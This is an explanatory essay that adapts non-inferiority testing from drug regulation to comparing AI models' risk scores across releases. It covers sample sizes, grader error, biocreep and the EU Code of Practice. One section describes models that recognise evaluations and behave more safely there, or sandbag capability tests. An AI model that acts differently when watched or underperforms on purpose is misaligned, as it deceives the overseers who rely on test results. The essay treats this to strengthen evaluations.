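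A reference's rate of harmful answers cannot be below zero, so a candidate that gives no harmful answers in 300 trials can be at most 1.2 percentage points worse than the reference, at the same level of confidence. The candidate therefore passes at a margin of 2 points but not at 1. Passing at a margin of 0.1 points would require about 3,700 trials without a harmful answer.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops tests for claims of this kind. The tests compare a model with a fixed safety threshold instead of a reference model. "Absent" means that the model's success rate is below the threshold, and the evaluator has to reject the assumption that it is at or above it. The paper derives exact tests that work with small samples, along with their power curves.

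Power matters because requiring zero harmful answers will fail many good models. To show that a rate is below 1% at the 2.5% error level, an evaluator could require 368 trials with no harmful answers. A model whose true rate is 0.1% would pass only 69% of the time. If the evaluator instead runs 555 trials and allows one harmful answer, the error level stays the same and the model passes about 89% of the time.

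Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the evidence after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. They report that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For the rates of 1% and 0.1%, the standard version of the test would stop after about 400 clean trials, and a harmful answer would add about 250 more. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every trial and stopping as soon as the model passes would produce too many false passes.

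Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, if a model solves none of the 40 tasks in a suite, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be almost 9%.

Clean results are particularly weak evidence about very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful outputs, with one rate half the other. If the rates are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, a clean result in 520 trials is only about 3% more likely under the lower rate. One harmful output is almost twice as likely under the higher rate, so it is far stronger evidence.

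The interpretation changes if the rates being compared are 0.5% and 1%. A clean result in 520 trials is then about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A single harmful output also favours the lower rate, because a model with the 1% rate would produce about five on average. Evaluators therefore cannot interpret a clean result or a single failure without specifying which rates they want to distinguish.

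An exact bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because further training, better tools or new ways of prompting may let it succeed at tasks it previously failed. A 1% bound on the success rate with one set of prompts and tools may be statistically correct but give little information about how often a skilled attacker would succeed with the model.

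### When every score has to pass

Developers usually test a candidate on many risk scores and may require it to pass on all of them. Under that rule, the evaluator needs no statistical correction for the number of tests, because adding tests does not increase the chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous candidate. A candidate that is worse than the reference by the margin or more on even one score can be accepted only if it passes that test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.

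Requiring a candidate to pass the test on every score can reject candidates that are as safe as their reference. With 20 independent scores and 90% power on each test, such a candidate passes all of them with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Raising this to 90% would require about 99.5% power on each test. In the example with a 4% compliance rate and a 1-point margin, that means about 15,700 requests per model for each score, almost twice the original 8,100. Results on related scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the problem less severe, but a developer cannot count on that without data.

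Suppose instead that a developer claims a candidate is "no worse" on each score it passes, whatever happens on the others. If the candidate is worse by exactly the margin on all 20 scores, there is a 40% chance that the developer will make at least one false claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for testing many capabilities. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves each of the 20 tests with an error level of 0.125%. The Simes correction considers all the results together and is less strict, but it requires assumptions about how the tests are related. The EMA likewise asks companies to plan for multiple testing when they want to draw several conclusions from one trial.

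Averaging the 20 scores would avoid these problems, but a margin of 1 point on the average would allow the score for one kind of harm to rise by almost 20 points if the other scores stayed the same. An average is a reasonable basis for a decision only if the harms are similar enough that a reduction in one makes up for an increase in another.

### Widening the margin to fit the budget

A small evaluation does not justify a wider margin, because its size does not change how much harm people will tolerate. Evaluators who need 32,000 requests but have 2,000 may want to widen the margin from 0.5 points to 2, since 2,000 requests would then be enough to give the candidate a good chance of passing. In the invented example of tolerable harm, that change would raise the number of additional harmful events allowed from one every two years to two every year.

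The FDA accepts some of this reasoning, which is partly why 50% became the customary preserved fraction in cardiovascular trials. Conversely, under its guidance, the FDA may ask for a stricter M2 when the control's effect is large, because a trial of practical size can then test it.

This concession is less dangerous in drug trials than it would be for AI risk scores. Because M1 caps the margin, even a trial with a relaxed M2 has to show that the drug works. Risk scores have no measured cap on the margin like M1. Headroom can provide a cap for a capability score, but only if the developer does not move the threshold.

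The EMA takes the stricter position that a company unable to test a small enough margin should admit it cannot demonstrate non-inferiority. This is the better rule for AI evaluations. It may not prevent a release, but it makes the developer defend the release on other grounds instead of presenting the margin it could test as a safe one.

Evaluators should seldom need to make that admission for propensity scores. If an answer costs 2 cents to generate and grade (an invented figure), 32,000 answers from each of two models cost about $1,300 in total. Writing thousands of genuinely different requests is harder, but much easier than recruiting thousands of patients. A developer that chooses a 2-point margin because testing a smaller one would cost too much should therefore have to publish what the smaller test would cost.

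The EMA's rule would make the most difference for capability suites and very rare harms. With 40 tasks and 20 points of headroom, an evaluator should report that the suite is too small to show that the candidate is no worse. The FDA recommends considering other kinds of trial when the necessary sample becomes impossibly large. AI developers can commission more tasks, or assume the candidate has crossed the threshold and give it the stronger safeguards a more dangerous model would need.

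## How weak tests and repeated releases undermine a margin

An evaluation can use enough requests for its margin and still pass a candidate much worse than its reference. Sample-size calculations assume that the recorded scores reflect what the two models do. If the evaluation misses harmful behaviour, those scores may be closer together than the true ones, and adding requests only makes the misleading difference look more certain. Even a sound test can fail to protect people over repeated releases, because small increases in harmful behaviour can each pass and add up to a large one.

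### Why careless work helps a candidate pass

*Assay sensitivity* is a study's ability to detect a difference of a given size if there is one. Careless work tends to hide real differences between treatments, which makes a superiority trial more likely to fail but a non-inferiority trial more likely to pass. *Through the looking glass* points out that a superiority trial shows it had assay sensitivity when it finds a benefit, whereas a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check.

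The FDA lists common reasons a trial can miss a difference between drugs, including patients who do not take their drug, patients who drop out, misclassified outcomes and other treatments with overlapping effects. Two drugs may give similar results because both work or because neither does, so FDA regulations have required companies since 1985 to assess whether a trial could have detected a difference. Similarly, two AI models may both get low risk scores because they are safe or because the evaluation did not reveal either model's dangerous capabilities or propensities.

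According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of trial participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An AI evaluation has the same problem if a provider's software sends some requests to the wrong model. Suppose the reference model complies with 4% of harmful requests and the candidate with 5%, and the evaluator tests a 1-point margin with 8,100 requests per model. If each model receives 10% of the other's requests, the expected difference falls from 1 point to 0.8, and the candidate's chance of passing rises to about 9%.

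### How AI evaluations lose sensitivity

Errors in grading have a similar effect. If a grader correctly flags a share *c* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

recorded difference = true difference × (*c* − *f*).

A grader that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones shrinks a true difference of 1 point to a measured 0.75. A grader that catches half of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one shrinks a true difference of 2 points to a measured 1. Suppose the margin is 2 points, each model gets 2,000 requests, and the true rates are 4% for the baseline and 6% for the candidate. The candidate would pass about 53% of the time with the second grader, compared with 2.5% with a grader that makes no errors.

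The formula assumes the grader makes the same errors on both models. If the candidate's harmful answers are subtler and the grader misses more of them, the candidate could appear safer than the reference. The evaluator should therefore have people check a sample of each model's answers separately.

Capability tests can lose sensitivity when the tasks are too easy or too hard. If the reference solves 95% of a suite, no candidate can score more than 5 points higher. With enough tasks, every candidate will then pass at a 10-point margin, even one that is far more capable. Tasks that neither model can solve also provide no information about the difference between them.

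For comparing two drugs, the EMA recommends a sensitive outcome, even if another outcome is more clinically relevant. It also generally prefers a continuous measure to a yes-or-no result. For a cyberattack test, an evaluator could count the steps each model completes, because a candidate may get much further than its reference without finishing the attack. The margin would then have to be set in steps and justified separately.

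*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or allowing more attempts. Evaluators may have spent months learning how to get good results from the reference but only days with the candidate. Suppose the reference scores 30% but could reach 32% with better elicitation, while the candidate scores 33% but could reach 45%. The recorded difference is 3 points, but the true difference is 13. Unequal elicitation can favour the candidate by hiding more of its capability, unlike a grader that makes the same errors on both models.

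Using identical prompts may not solve this, because the best prompt for one model may be poor for another. A fairer method is to spend the same effort improving each model's setup and record how the scores rise as that effort increases. If the candidate's score is still rising when time runs out, the evaluator has not found the candidate's limit.

Published reports may leave it unclear whether a low score reflects limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards that were active during the test, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which asks developers to describe the elicitation, the safeguards and any comparison between automated and human graders. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet it with an insensitive test, but readers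 would have a better chance of noticing the test's insensitivity.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators have found that some models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and that some behave differently when they do. This can make a model's compliance rate look lower in a test than it is in real use. In a capability test, a model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

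If the candidate and the reference recognise tests equally often and refuse more when they do, the measured difference between their compliance rates shrinks. The comparison is more misleading if only the candidate recognises the test. Suppose the reference complies with 4% of harmful requests in both tests and real use. The candidate complies with 8% in real use, but it recognises 60% of the test requests and refuses all of them. If it complies with 8% of the rest, its recorded rate is 3.2%, so it appears safer than the reference even though it is twice as likely to comply in real use.

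A superiority test would not protect against this error either. The EMA suggests a superiority trial as an alternative when assay sensitivity is doubtful, because ordinary carelessness does not make a drug look better than its control. But an error that favours the candidate can make it look better, so a significantly better score does not adequately address evaluation awareness.

If the candidate recognises some requests as tests, an evaluator could treat its results on them as missing data. The FDA suggests filling in missing results by assuming that the new drug is worse by the margin. With a 1-point margin, the evaluator would assume that the candidate's rate of harmful answers on those requests is the reference's rate plus 1 point. If the candidate recognises 10% of all requests, this adds only 0.1 points to the estimated difference, which is too little if the candidate would comply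 much more often in real use. Counting every recognised request as a harmful answer would add almost 10 points, and nearly any candidate would fail. Neither assumption gives a good estimate of real behaviour, and a model may recognise a test without revealing it.

The better remedy is to make the tests harder to recognise, for example by basing them on real conversations and using the same tools and system prompt as the product. The evaluator can also add signs of testing to some requests and remove them from others, then compare each model's rates with and without these cues. If the cues change the candidate's behaviour much more than the reference's, a pass at a small margin is not credible.

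### Testing the test with a model known to be worse

A *positive control* is a case where the evaluator knows there is a difference and checks whether the test finds it. With the unmitigated model, the evaluator can check only whether the test finds very large differences, so they also need a control that is worse by about the margin.

An evaluator can make a test sample with a known expected increase in harmful answers by mixing answers from two models. If the reference complies with 4% of requests and its unmitigated version with 90%, the evaluator can take 8,100 new answers from the reference and replace 94 of them, chosen at random, with the unmitigated model's answers to the same requests. The mixture should contain about 81 additional harmful answers, an increase of 1 percentage point. The grader then scores the mixture without knowing which model wrote each answer. With accurate grading,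 a comparison with another 8,100 answers from the reference would find a significant increase almost 90% of the time.

The replacement answers should be about as hard to grade as the candidate's. If the unmitigated model gives blatant instructions but the candidate's harmful details are hidden in otherwise cautious answers, the grader could pass this check and still miss those details. The mixture mainly tests the grading, so it provides little evidence about elicitation or evaluation awareness.

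For a capability test, the positive control could be the reference model with better tools, or with ten attempts at each task instead of one. If the change has raised scores on similar tasks, it should raise them in this evaluation too. If it doesn't, the tasks may be too easy or too hard to reveal a more capable candidate.

The evaluator should record in advance what result the control must produce. The EMA wants companies to plan their assessment of assay sensitivity in the trial protocol. If a trial has a placebo group, the EMA expects the established drug to beat placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. An AI evaluator can similarly compare the gap between the reference and its unmitigated version with the gap at the previous release. If the gap has fallen from 86 points to 60, the evaluator should find out why before interpreting the candidate's result.

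Some evaluations may be unsuitable for non-inferiority claims even when run carefully. The FDA notes that for some conditions, such as depression, anxiety and insomnia, even well-designed trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo. Non-inferiority trials for these conditions may therefore be uninformative. Similarly, an AI test that often fails to distinguish between models that clearly differ in how dangerous they are should not be the basis for a non-inferiority claim.

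### When a stricter margin helps

An evaluator who has a reasonable estimate of an error's size can compensate for it with a stricter margin. If the grader records only 0.75 points for every true point, the evaluator should compare the recorded difference with a margin of 0.75 instead of 1. If earlier models gained up to 3 points on a capability suite when people improved their prompts after release, the evaluator could reduce a 10-point margin to 7. The smaller margin would roughly double the number of tasks needed, from 210 to about 430 if the models differ on a fifth of them.

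This is the kind of specific discount that the FDA recommends. The agency acknowledges that it may not be clear how large a discount is needed until a trial has ended, and that companies usually cannot correct for poor quality afterwards. An AI developer could decide beforehand how the margin will depend on the grader's error rates, and then measure those rates. Choosing the discount after seeing the candidate's result would give the developer the same freedom as choosing the margin at that point.

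If a test detects nothing, the evaluator has to repair it, because reducing the margin will not help. When a grader misses every harmful answer, both models score zero, and the candidate will pass at any margin, given enough requests.

### Reusing an old reference score

An AI evaluator who compares a candidate's score with one the reference got months ago relies on a form of the constancy assumption, because the reference might score differently under today's conditions.

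Suppose the old grader flagged 4% of the reference's answers and would have flagged 5% of the candidate's. A new, more lenient grader flags only three quarters of the answers that the old one would have flagged, so it flags 3.75% of the candidate's. The candidate looks slightly safer than the reference if its new score is compared with the reference's old one. Regrading the reference's stored answers with the new grader would lower its rate to 3%, and the candidate would correctly appear worse.

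An update can also make a grader worse at telling good items from bad, as Zhang and Yang found in their study of research-proposal graders. After an update, Mistral-Small gave almost every proposal the same score, and the average gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who checked only the comments might have missed the problem. The newer Qwen and Gemma graders separated sound from flawed proposals better than their predecessors, so replacing a grader can also make an evaluation more sensitive.

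Zhang and Yang recommend different responses depending on how a new grader changes the scores. If it shifts all scores but keeps the items in the same order, the evaluator can convert the old scores to the new scale. If it changes the order, no conversion will recover the new scores, so the evaluator has to grade the old items again. The evaluator should not use a grader that gives almost everything the same score. They propose about 200 gradings of a fixed set of examples to find out which case applies. The set should include ordinary items, because Gemma's update made its grading stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the special set but only 0.11 on the general pool, where the interval included zero.

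Regrading stored answers does not help if the questions or tools have changed. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. An older model's multiple-choice score would be a poor reference for a candidate that answered the open-ended version. McCaslin and colleagues also report that companies have compared their models' scores on general capabilities with competitors' outdated scores, which made their own models look better. They warn that the same could happen with safety results.

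Running the reference again on the current test solves most of these problems. Developers should therefore keep the reference's weights, system prompt and safeguards for as long as they intend to use it. If only another company can run the reference, and that company has withdrawn it, developers may have only the old score. In that case, comparing the new model directly with a fixed threshold is probably more defensible than claiming non-inferiority.

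Rerunning the reference can also show that the margin is out of date. In the earlier cyberattack example, suppose better tools raise the reference's score on the same tasks from 30% to 42%. A 10-point margin would now allow the candidate to score 52%, above the 50% threshold. The EMA similarly warns that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the control performs differently than the company assumed when setting it.

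Attackers' methods change too. If both models have learned to refuse last year's attacks, last year's test will give both similarly low scores. An evaluator should therefore test both models on current attacks, but the standard could still be too lenient. If the reference complied with 4% of requests when the developer accepted it and complies with 30% under new attacks, showing that a new model is no worse than the reference no longer provides much reassurance.

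### How small increases accumulate

If each accepted candidate becomes the reference for the next one, and each may be worse than its reference by almost δ, then after *k* releases the model may be worse than the original reference by almost *k* × δ. With 20 points of headroom and a margin of 10 points, two releases can use up almost all the headroom.

Drug statisticians call the same problem *biocreep*. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of trials. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, calls it a major concern for coronary stents and artificial valves, where manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous one. The trials it reviewed often had relative margins above 1.5. If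 three successive generations were each allowed a ratio of 1.5, the rate of bad outcomes could rise to about 3.4 times its original level.

A developer is unlikely to use the whole margin at every release, because a candidate that is worse by exactly δ passes only 2.5% of the time, but a candidate that is worse by less is more likely to pass. If an evaluation has 90% power for an equally safe candidate, one that is worse by half the margin passes about 37% of the time, and about 90% of the time with four times as many requests. A larger evaluation therefore enforces the margin better at each release, but it also makes it easier for a developer to release a long series of models that are each slightly worse than the last.

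### How often biocreep happens in drug trials

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports a simulation that varied the quality of new drugs over time, the choice of control and how the analysis handled uncertainty about the control's effect. Biocreep was rare unless the control's effect changed from one trial to the next. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes another cause of biocreep. If patients do not stick to their assigned treatments, a worse drug is more likely to pass and become the standard, so the next trial compares its new drug with a weaker control.

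In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) examined the margins of 174 real trials. They simulated each trial 10,000 times with its actual margin and sample size and calculated how often a treatment that passed was truly worse than its control. This frequency depends on how many worse treatments enter the trials, so they used three assumptions about that number.

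| Share of all new treatments that are truly worse (assumed) | Average share among treatments that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The tests removed some of the worse treatments under every assumption, but under the middle assumption about half of the treatments that passed were still worse. The median across trials was 56%. It was lower in cancer trials (40%) than in psychiatry or diabetes trials (63%), and lower when the outcome was death.

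Gladstone and Vach count any true disadvantage, however small, so these figures do not show that half of all accepted treatments are materially inferior. They also cite two studies of actual trials, one of them their own, in which the average difference between new and old treatments was close to zero. If that holds generally, losses and gains roughly cancel out, and the first row is more realistic than the second. Gladstone and Vach warn, however, that the average could be negative in particular fields.

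The same reasoning applies to AI propensity scores. The next table uses hypothetical candidates whose true changes in compliance vary around an average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The margin is 1 point, and a candidate as safe as its reference has a 90% chance of passing each evaluation. Each candidate that passes becomes the next reference.

| Average true change among all candidates (invented) | Share that pass | Average true change among those that pass | Total after ten releases |
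|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −0.18 points | −1.8 points |
| +0.5 points | 43% | +0.11 points | +1.1 points |
| +1 point | 15% | +0.34 points | +3.4 points |

If candidates are on average as safe as their references, the tests gradually improve safety, because they reject worse candidates more often than better ones. If developers regularly make their models less cautious, for example to reduce unnecessary refusals, the rate rises despite the tests. A developer can estimate the average difference in safety between candidates and references from its own past releases.

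Developers try to make each model more capable, so most candidates will be "worse" on a score that measures dangerous ability. These increases are in the same direction, so they add up across releases. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's finding that biocreep is rare in drug trials is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare for dangerous-capability scores.

### Limiting the total increase

A developer can limit the total loss across releases by comparing every candidate with the same permanent reference instead of the latest release. If the margin is 10 points, no later candidate may be 10 points worse than the original, however many releases come between them. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the original control's placebo-controlled trials. Comparing each drug only with its predecessor could let small losses go undetected.

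A developer could also set a total allowance and divide it among releases. With 20 points of headroom, it might reserve half and allow each of the next four releases 2.5 points. The margin could instead halve with each release, for example from 5 points to 2.5, then 1.25 and 0.63. The total would then stay below 10 points no matter how many releases followed.

These methods require very different amounts of testing. The table covers four releases and again assumes that the models being compared differ on a fifth of the tasks.

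| Method | Largest total increase allowed | Tasks needed for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points against the previous release | 40 points | 210 |
| 10 points against a permanent reference | 10 points | 210 |
| 2.5 points against the previous release | 10 points | 3,400 |
| Margins that halve from 5 points | 9.4 points | 840, rising to 54,000 |

Dividing an allowance equally among four releases requires each test to be sixteen times as large. Successive models may differ on fewer tasks than models several generations apart, which would reduce this increase, but probably not enough to make the smaller margins practical for capability suites. Dividing the allowance is more feasible for propensity scores because requests are cheap.

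A permanent reference requires the developer to keep an old model running, and that model may not work with new tools. The tasks also have to suit both the old model and a much stronger candidate. If the reference's compliance rate rises as attackers improve, the standard will loosen. An absolute limit on the candidate's score would prevent that.

Comparing only with the original model could also let a developer lose later improvements. If the original complied with 4% of harmful requests and the current model complies with 1%, a candidate at 4% would be no worse than the original. To prevent this, the developer could replace the permanent reference whenever a new model is significantly safer, but never with one that is only non-inferior. Without the requirement for a significant improvement, a model could become the reference through a lucky result.

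*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* offers another way to avoid biocreep when researchers are looking for the shortest effective treatment. It tests all the treatment lengths in one trial, rather than testing a slightly shorter course, making that the new control and repeating the process. An AI developer could similarly test several versions of a model together, or run the last few releases alongside the original whenever it changes the test. This would show the whole trend across versions under one set of conditions.

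Any allowance needs a numerical scale. If a developer describes one model's risk as "very low" and its successor's as "low", readers cannot tell how much of the allowance the change has used. The rating may have risen because the new model is more dangerous, or because the developer learned something that also applies to the old one. Testing both models again under the same conditions would help to distinguish these explanations.

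Most developers would probably do best with a permanent reference, an absolute limit and a separate comparison with the current model. The comparison with the current model can reveal a sudden deterioration, while the other two limit the total deterioration across releases. If a candidate fails against the permanent reference because capabilities have risen, the developer should not switch to a newer reference to make it pass. The failure means the original safety judgement no longer covers the candidate, so the developer has to assess the new model afresh or add stronger safeguards.

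## Who should fix the margin, and on what grounds

A permanent reference and an absolute limit protect people only if somebody chooses suitable values for both. In medicine, the company developing a drug (the *sponsor*) proposes the margin and has to defend it, and the regulator can refuse to approve the drug. AI developers mostly propose the margin and approve the model themselves.

### How sponsors and regulators share the work

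According to a 2010 report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the sponsor of a US drug trial chooses the control drug, estimates its effect and sets the margin. The sponsor can ask the FDA to review the margin before the trial but does not have to follow its advice. The FDA has more power later, when the sponsor applies for approval.

Sponsors have good reason to take the advice anyway, because a sponsor that ignores the FDA's doubts risks paying for a large trial that the agency will not accept. The GAO reviewed 175 new drug applications from fiscal years 2002 to 2009, and 43 of them included evidence from a non-inferiority trial. By the end of 2009 the FDA had approved 29 of those 43, including 18 mainly on that evidence, and had decided not to approve the other 14. Some of those refusals may have had nothing to do with the margin.

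Past decisions narrow the sponsor's choice too. The FDA is willing to accept a margin from an earlier trial for the same disease if the evidence behind it is relevant to the new trial. The EMA wants sponsors to follow any margins in its guidance for particular diseases. An AI developer has no such precedents, since no regulator appears to have accepted or refused a margin on a risk score.

Meeting the margin allows a sponsor to claim that its drug is no worse, but it does not guarantee approval. Under the EMA's draft, the regulator also considers the drug's other benefits and risks and the quality of the trial.

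### Irreversible harm and danger to other people

US law requires a new drug to work, but does not generally require it to work as well as older drugs. Critics therefore complained that M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, imposed a standard that Congress had not passed. The FDA replies with a 1995 statement by President Clinton and Vice President Gore, which the agency published as its own position. Under that statement, a new treatment must be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease threatens life or can cause irreversible harm, such as a stroke, or when the disease is contagious and has serious consequences for others' health.

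The danger to others matters because they have not agreed to the risk. A patient might accept a weaker antibiotic because it has fewer side effects, but the people that patient could infect had no part in that choice.

Most misuse of AI models raises the same problem, because the

person who asks a model for help with a fraud or a cyberattack is not the victim. A model's popularity with its users therefore does not show that the people at risk accept it. Help with biological weapons meets both of the FDA's grounds for strictness, because the deaths would be irreversible and an epidemic would spread to people who had never used the model. Fraud also harms other people, but banks can sometimes recover the money, which is a reason for a somewhat looser margin. If a model gives its own users bad advice about a hobby, neither ground applies.

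### The complaint that M2 is subjective

When the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010, EFSPI, the federation of industry statisticians, asked it to drop M2. EFSPI argued that passing against M1 shows that a drug works, and that this should be enough. It called the choice of a preserved fraction subjective and often poorly understood, and predicted that companies would arrive at different values of M2 because they would consult different advisers. The FDA kept M2 and, as Pink Sheet reported, did not redefine it in the final version.

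M2 is subjective in that no data can establish how much loss is acceptable. Dropping it would not remove that judgement, because a regulator that tests only against M1 has accepted losing almost all of the control's effect. M1 also depends on judgement, since somebody has to choose which past trials are relevant and how much to discount their results. If companies choose inconsistent values, the regulator can set one value for each disease, or at least require each company to publish its reasons.

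EFSPI's objection to tying M2 to trial design is harder to answer. A drug tested against a placebo only has to beat it, but the same drug in a non-inferiority trial has to preserve a fraction of an existing drug's effect. EFSPI argued that this requirement should depend on whether an effective treatment exists, not on which trial the sponsor chooses. The FDA's 1995 grounds support this argument because they concern the disease rather than the trial.

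AI developers could exploit the same inconsistency. A developer free to choose between an absolute threshold and a comparison with its previous model would choose whichever its candidate was more likely to pass. The type of harm should determine which tests are necessary, and the developer should not be able to avoid one by designing the evaluation differently.

The federation also asked what M2 should be when the outcome is death, and whether it would have to be zero. The FDA had in effect already answered in the reteplase case, where it tolerated up to about one additional death per 100 patients. With a margin of zero, only drugs proven better than the control could pass. An AI developer that says it tolerates no increase in the risk of a catastrophe likewise needs to prove that each new model is safer than the last, or else it is accepting some increase without saying how large.

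AI risk scores have no measured cap like M1, so subjectivity is a greater problem for them than for drugs, and it matters more who chooses the margin.

### Whether benefits can justify a wider margin

A new product may be slightly worse on one outcome and much better on others. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug that has fewer serious side effects, is easier to tolerate or has some other advantage over existing treatments. Its guidance is not entirely clear about what evidence of the advantage is required. One passage refers to a drug that trials have "shown" to have an important advantage, while another only lists advantages among the reasons for flexibility.

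The EMA is firmer and does not let a sponsor widen the margin because it expects the drug to have other advantages. If the trial demonstrates an advantage, the agency can consider it when weighing benefits against risks, and may accept a modest loss of efficacy. If a sponsor thinks its drug will be less effective but safer, the EMA advises planning the trial to show that the drug is better than placebo and safer than the control.

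Unexpectedly for an industry body, EFSPI objected to the FDA's wider margin for drugs that were clearly safer or that patients were more likely to take. It pointed out that such a drug could be more valuable overall even if it was slightly less effective. But milder side effects do not make a drug more effective, and EFSPI argued that the wider margin would lead to logical inconsistencies.

In the earlier invented AI example, the reference model complies with 4.0% of harmful requests and the candidate with 4.6%. With 40,000 requests per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Suppose the margin derived from tolerable harm is 0.5 points, and the developer expects the candidate to be much more useful to its customers.

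If the developer follows the FDA's approach, it can argue before the test for a margin of 1 point. The candidate then passes, and the developer can call it non-inferior. Under the EMA's approach, the margin stays at 0.5 points and the candidate fails. The developer could still argue for release, but it would have to admit that the candidate may be materially more dangerous and provide evidence that the benefits outweigh the added risk. Under the earlier assumptions, a difference of 0.9 points means 0.9 additional harmful events a year. At $20 million an event, the developer would need to show benefits of more than $18 million a year.

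Both approaches could lead to the same release, but the EMA's is better suited to AI. Before release, a developer can only forecast the benefits, and it profits from a high forecast. In the earlier cost-benefit example, benefits of $5 million a year justified a margin of 0.25 points. If the true benefits were $2 million a year, the margin should have been 0.1 points, but the model would already have passed by the time anybody discovered the mistake.

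Widening the margin can also count the candidate's benefits twice, if the evaluator already used them to decide how many harmful events are tolerable. Once a regulator has accepted a wide margin for an unusually useful model, later developers will ask for the same margin for models that are no more useful than their predecessors.

Some advantages are known before the test. The EMA gives the example of a drug that is easier to administer, and the equivalent for an AI model might be a lower price. But a cheaper model will probably attract more users, including people who want to misuse it, so a low price requires a stricter margin even though it may be a good reason to release the model.

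The case for the FDA's flexibility is strongest when a model's benefit is to reduce the same kind of harm it could cause. A model that helps attackers find software flaws may also help companies repair them, and refusing to release it could leave more systems vulnerable. The developer should include that effect in its estimate of harmful events, so that critics can examine the evidence for it and no separate allowance is needed.

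### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest thing to an official non-inferiority rule for AI models. According to the European Commission, 13 independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants took part. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

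In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* and skip some of its duties. The status applies to one type of risk at a time, so a model could have it for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

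- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

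The first condition allows a model released before July 2025 to serve as a reference even if it never completed the Code's assessment. This matters more for propensities than for capabilities. Older models are weaker than current ones, so a candidate that matches their capabilities is unlikely to be at the frontier, but they may have had poor safeguards. Only the third condition protects against choosing a reference with poor safeguards, and it depends on the developer recognising the problem.

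For the candidate to qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The candidate must also score no higher than the reference on all relevant "light-weight benchmarks", "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

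### A tolerance without a number

The Code does not specify how large an error is "negligible" or which increases are "minor". Only the allowance for minor increases is a non-inferiority margin in the sense used for drugs, because it permits a real change, while the margin of error describes the imprecision of a measurement. The phrase "no material increase" in risk also does not specify how much harm is permitted.

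Some tolerance is unavoidable, because chance alone can make an unchanged model score higher. With five independent benchmarks and few ties, a candidate identical to its reference would meet a literal version of the rule on all five only about 3% of the time.

Suppose a reference model solves 60 of 200 tasks and a candidate solves 62. The observed increase is 1 percentage point, which a developer might well call negligible. But if the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +10 points. That includes an increase of 9 points, which few people would call minor. So the developer's conclusion depends on whether it judges the observed difference or the upper end of the interval.

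Samwald and colleagues provide some basis for insisting on the upper end of the interval, because they require the developer to account for uncertainty, including measurement error, by adding a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Unlike a wider non-inferiority margin, a wider safety margin makes the rule stricter. If the tolerated increase were 5 points and the safety margin 2, a cautious developer would require the upper end of the interval to be below 3 points. The benchmarks also have to meet the Code's general standard for evaluations, and the Code suggests large enough samples and measures of statistical power as evidence that they do. But the Code gives no number for the safety margin either.

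The developer judges whether the candidate is "similarly safe" to the reference. It must justify that status and its choice of reference in the report it sends to the AI Office, which can ask for more samples of the model's answers. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the justification before the model goes on sale. In some cases the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. The interim report need not contain the justification for "similarly safe" status.

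The European Commission has been able to enforce developers' obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. It says the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, but there seems to be none on Appendix 2 yet. Such guidance could usefully give a number for each kind of risk, or at least a rule for calculating one.

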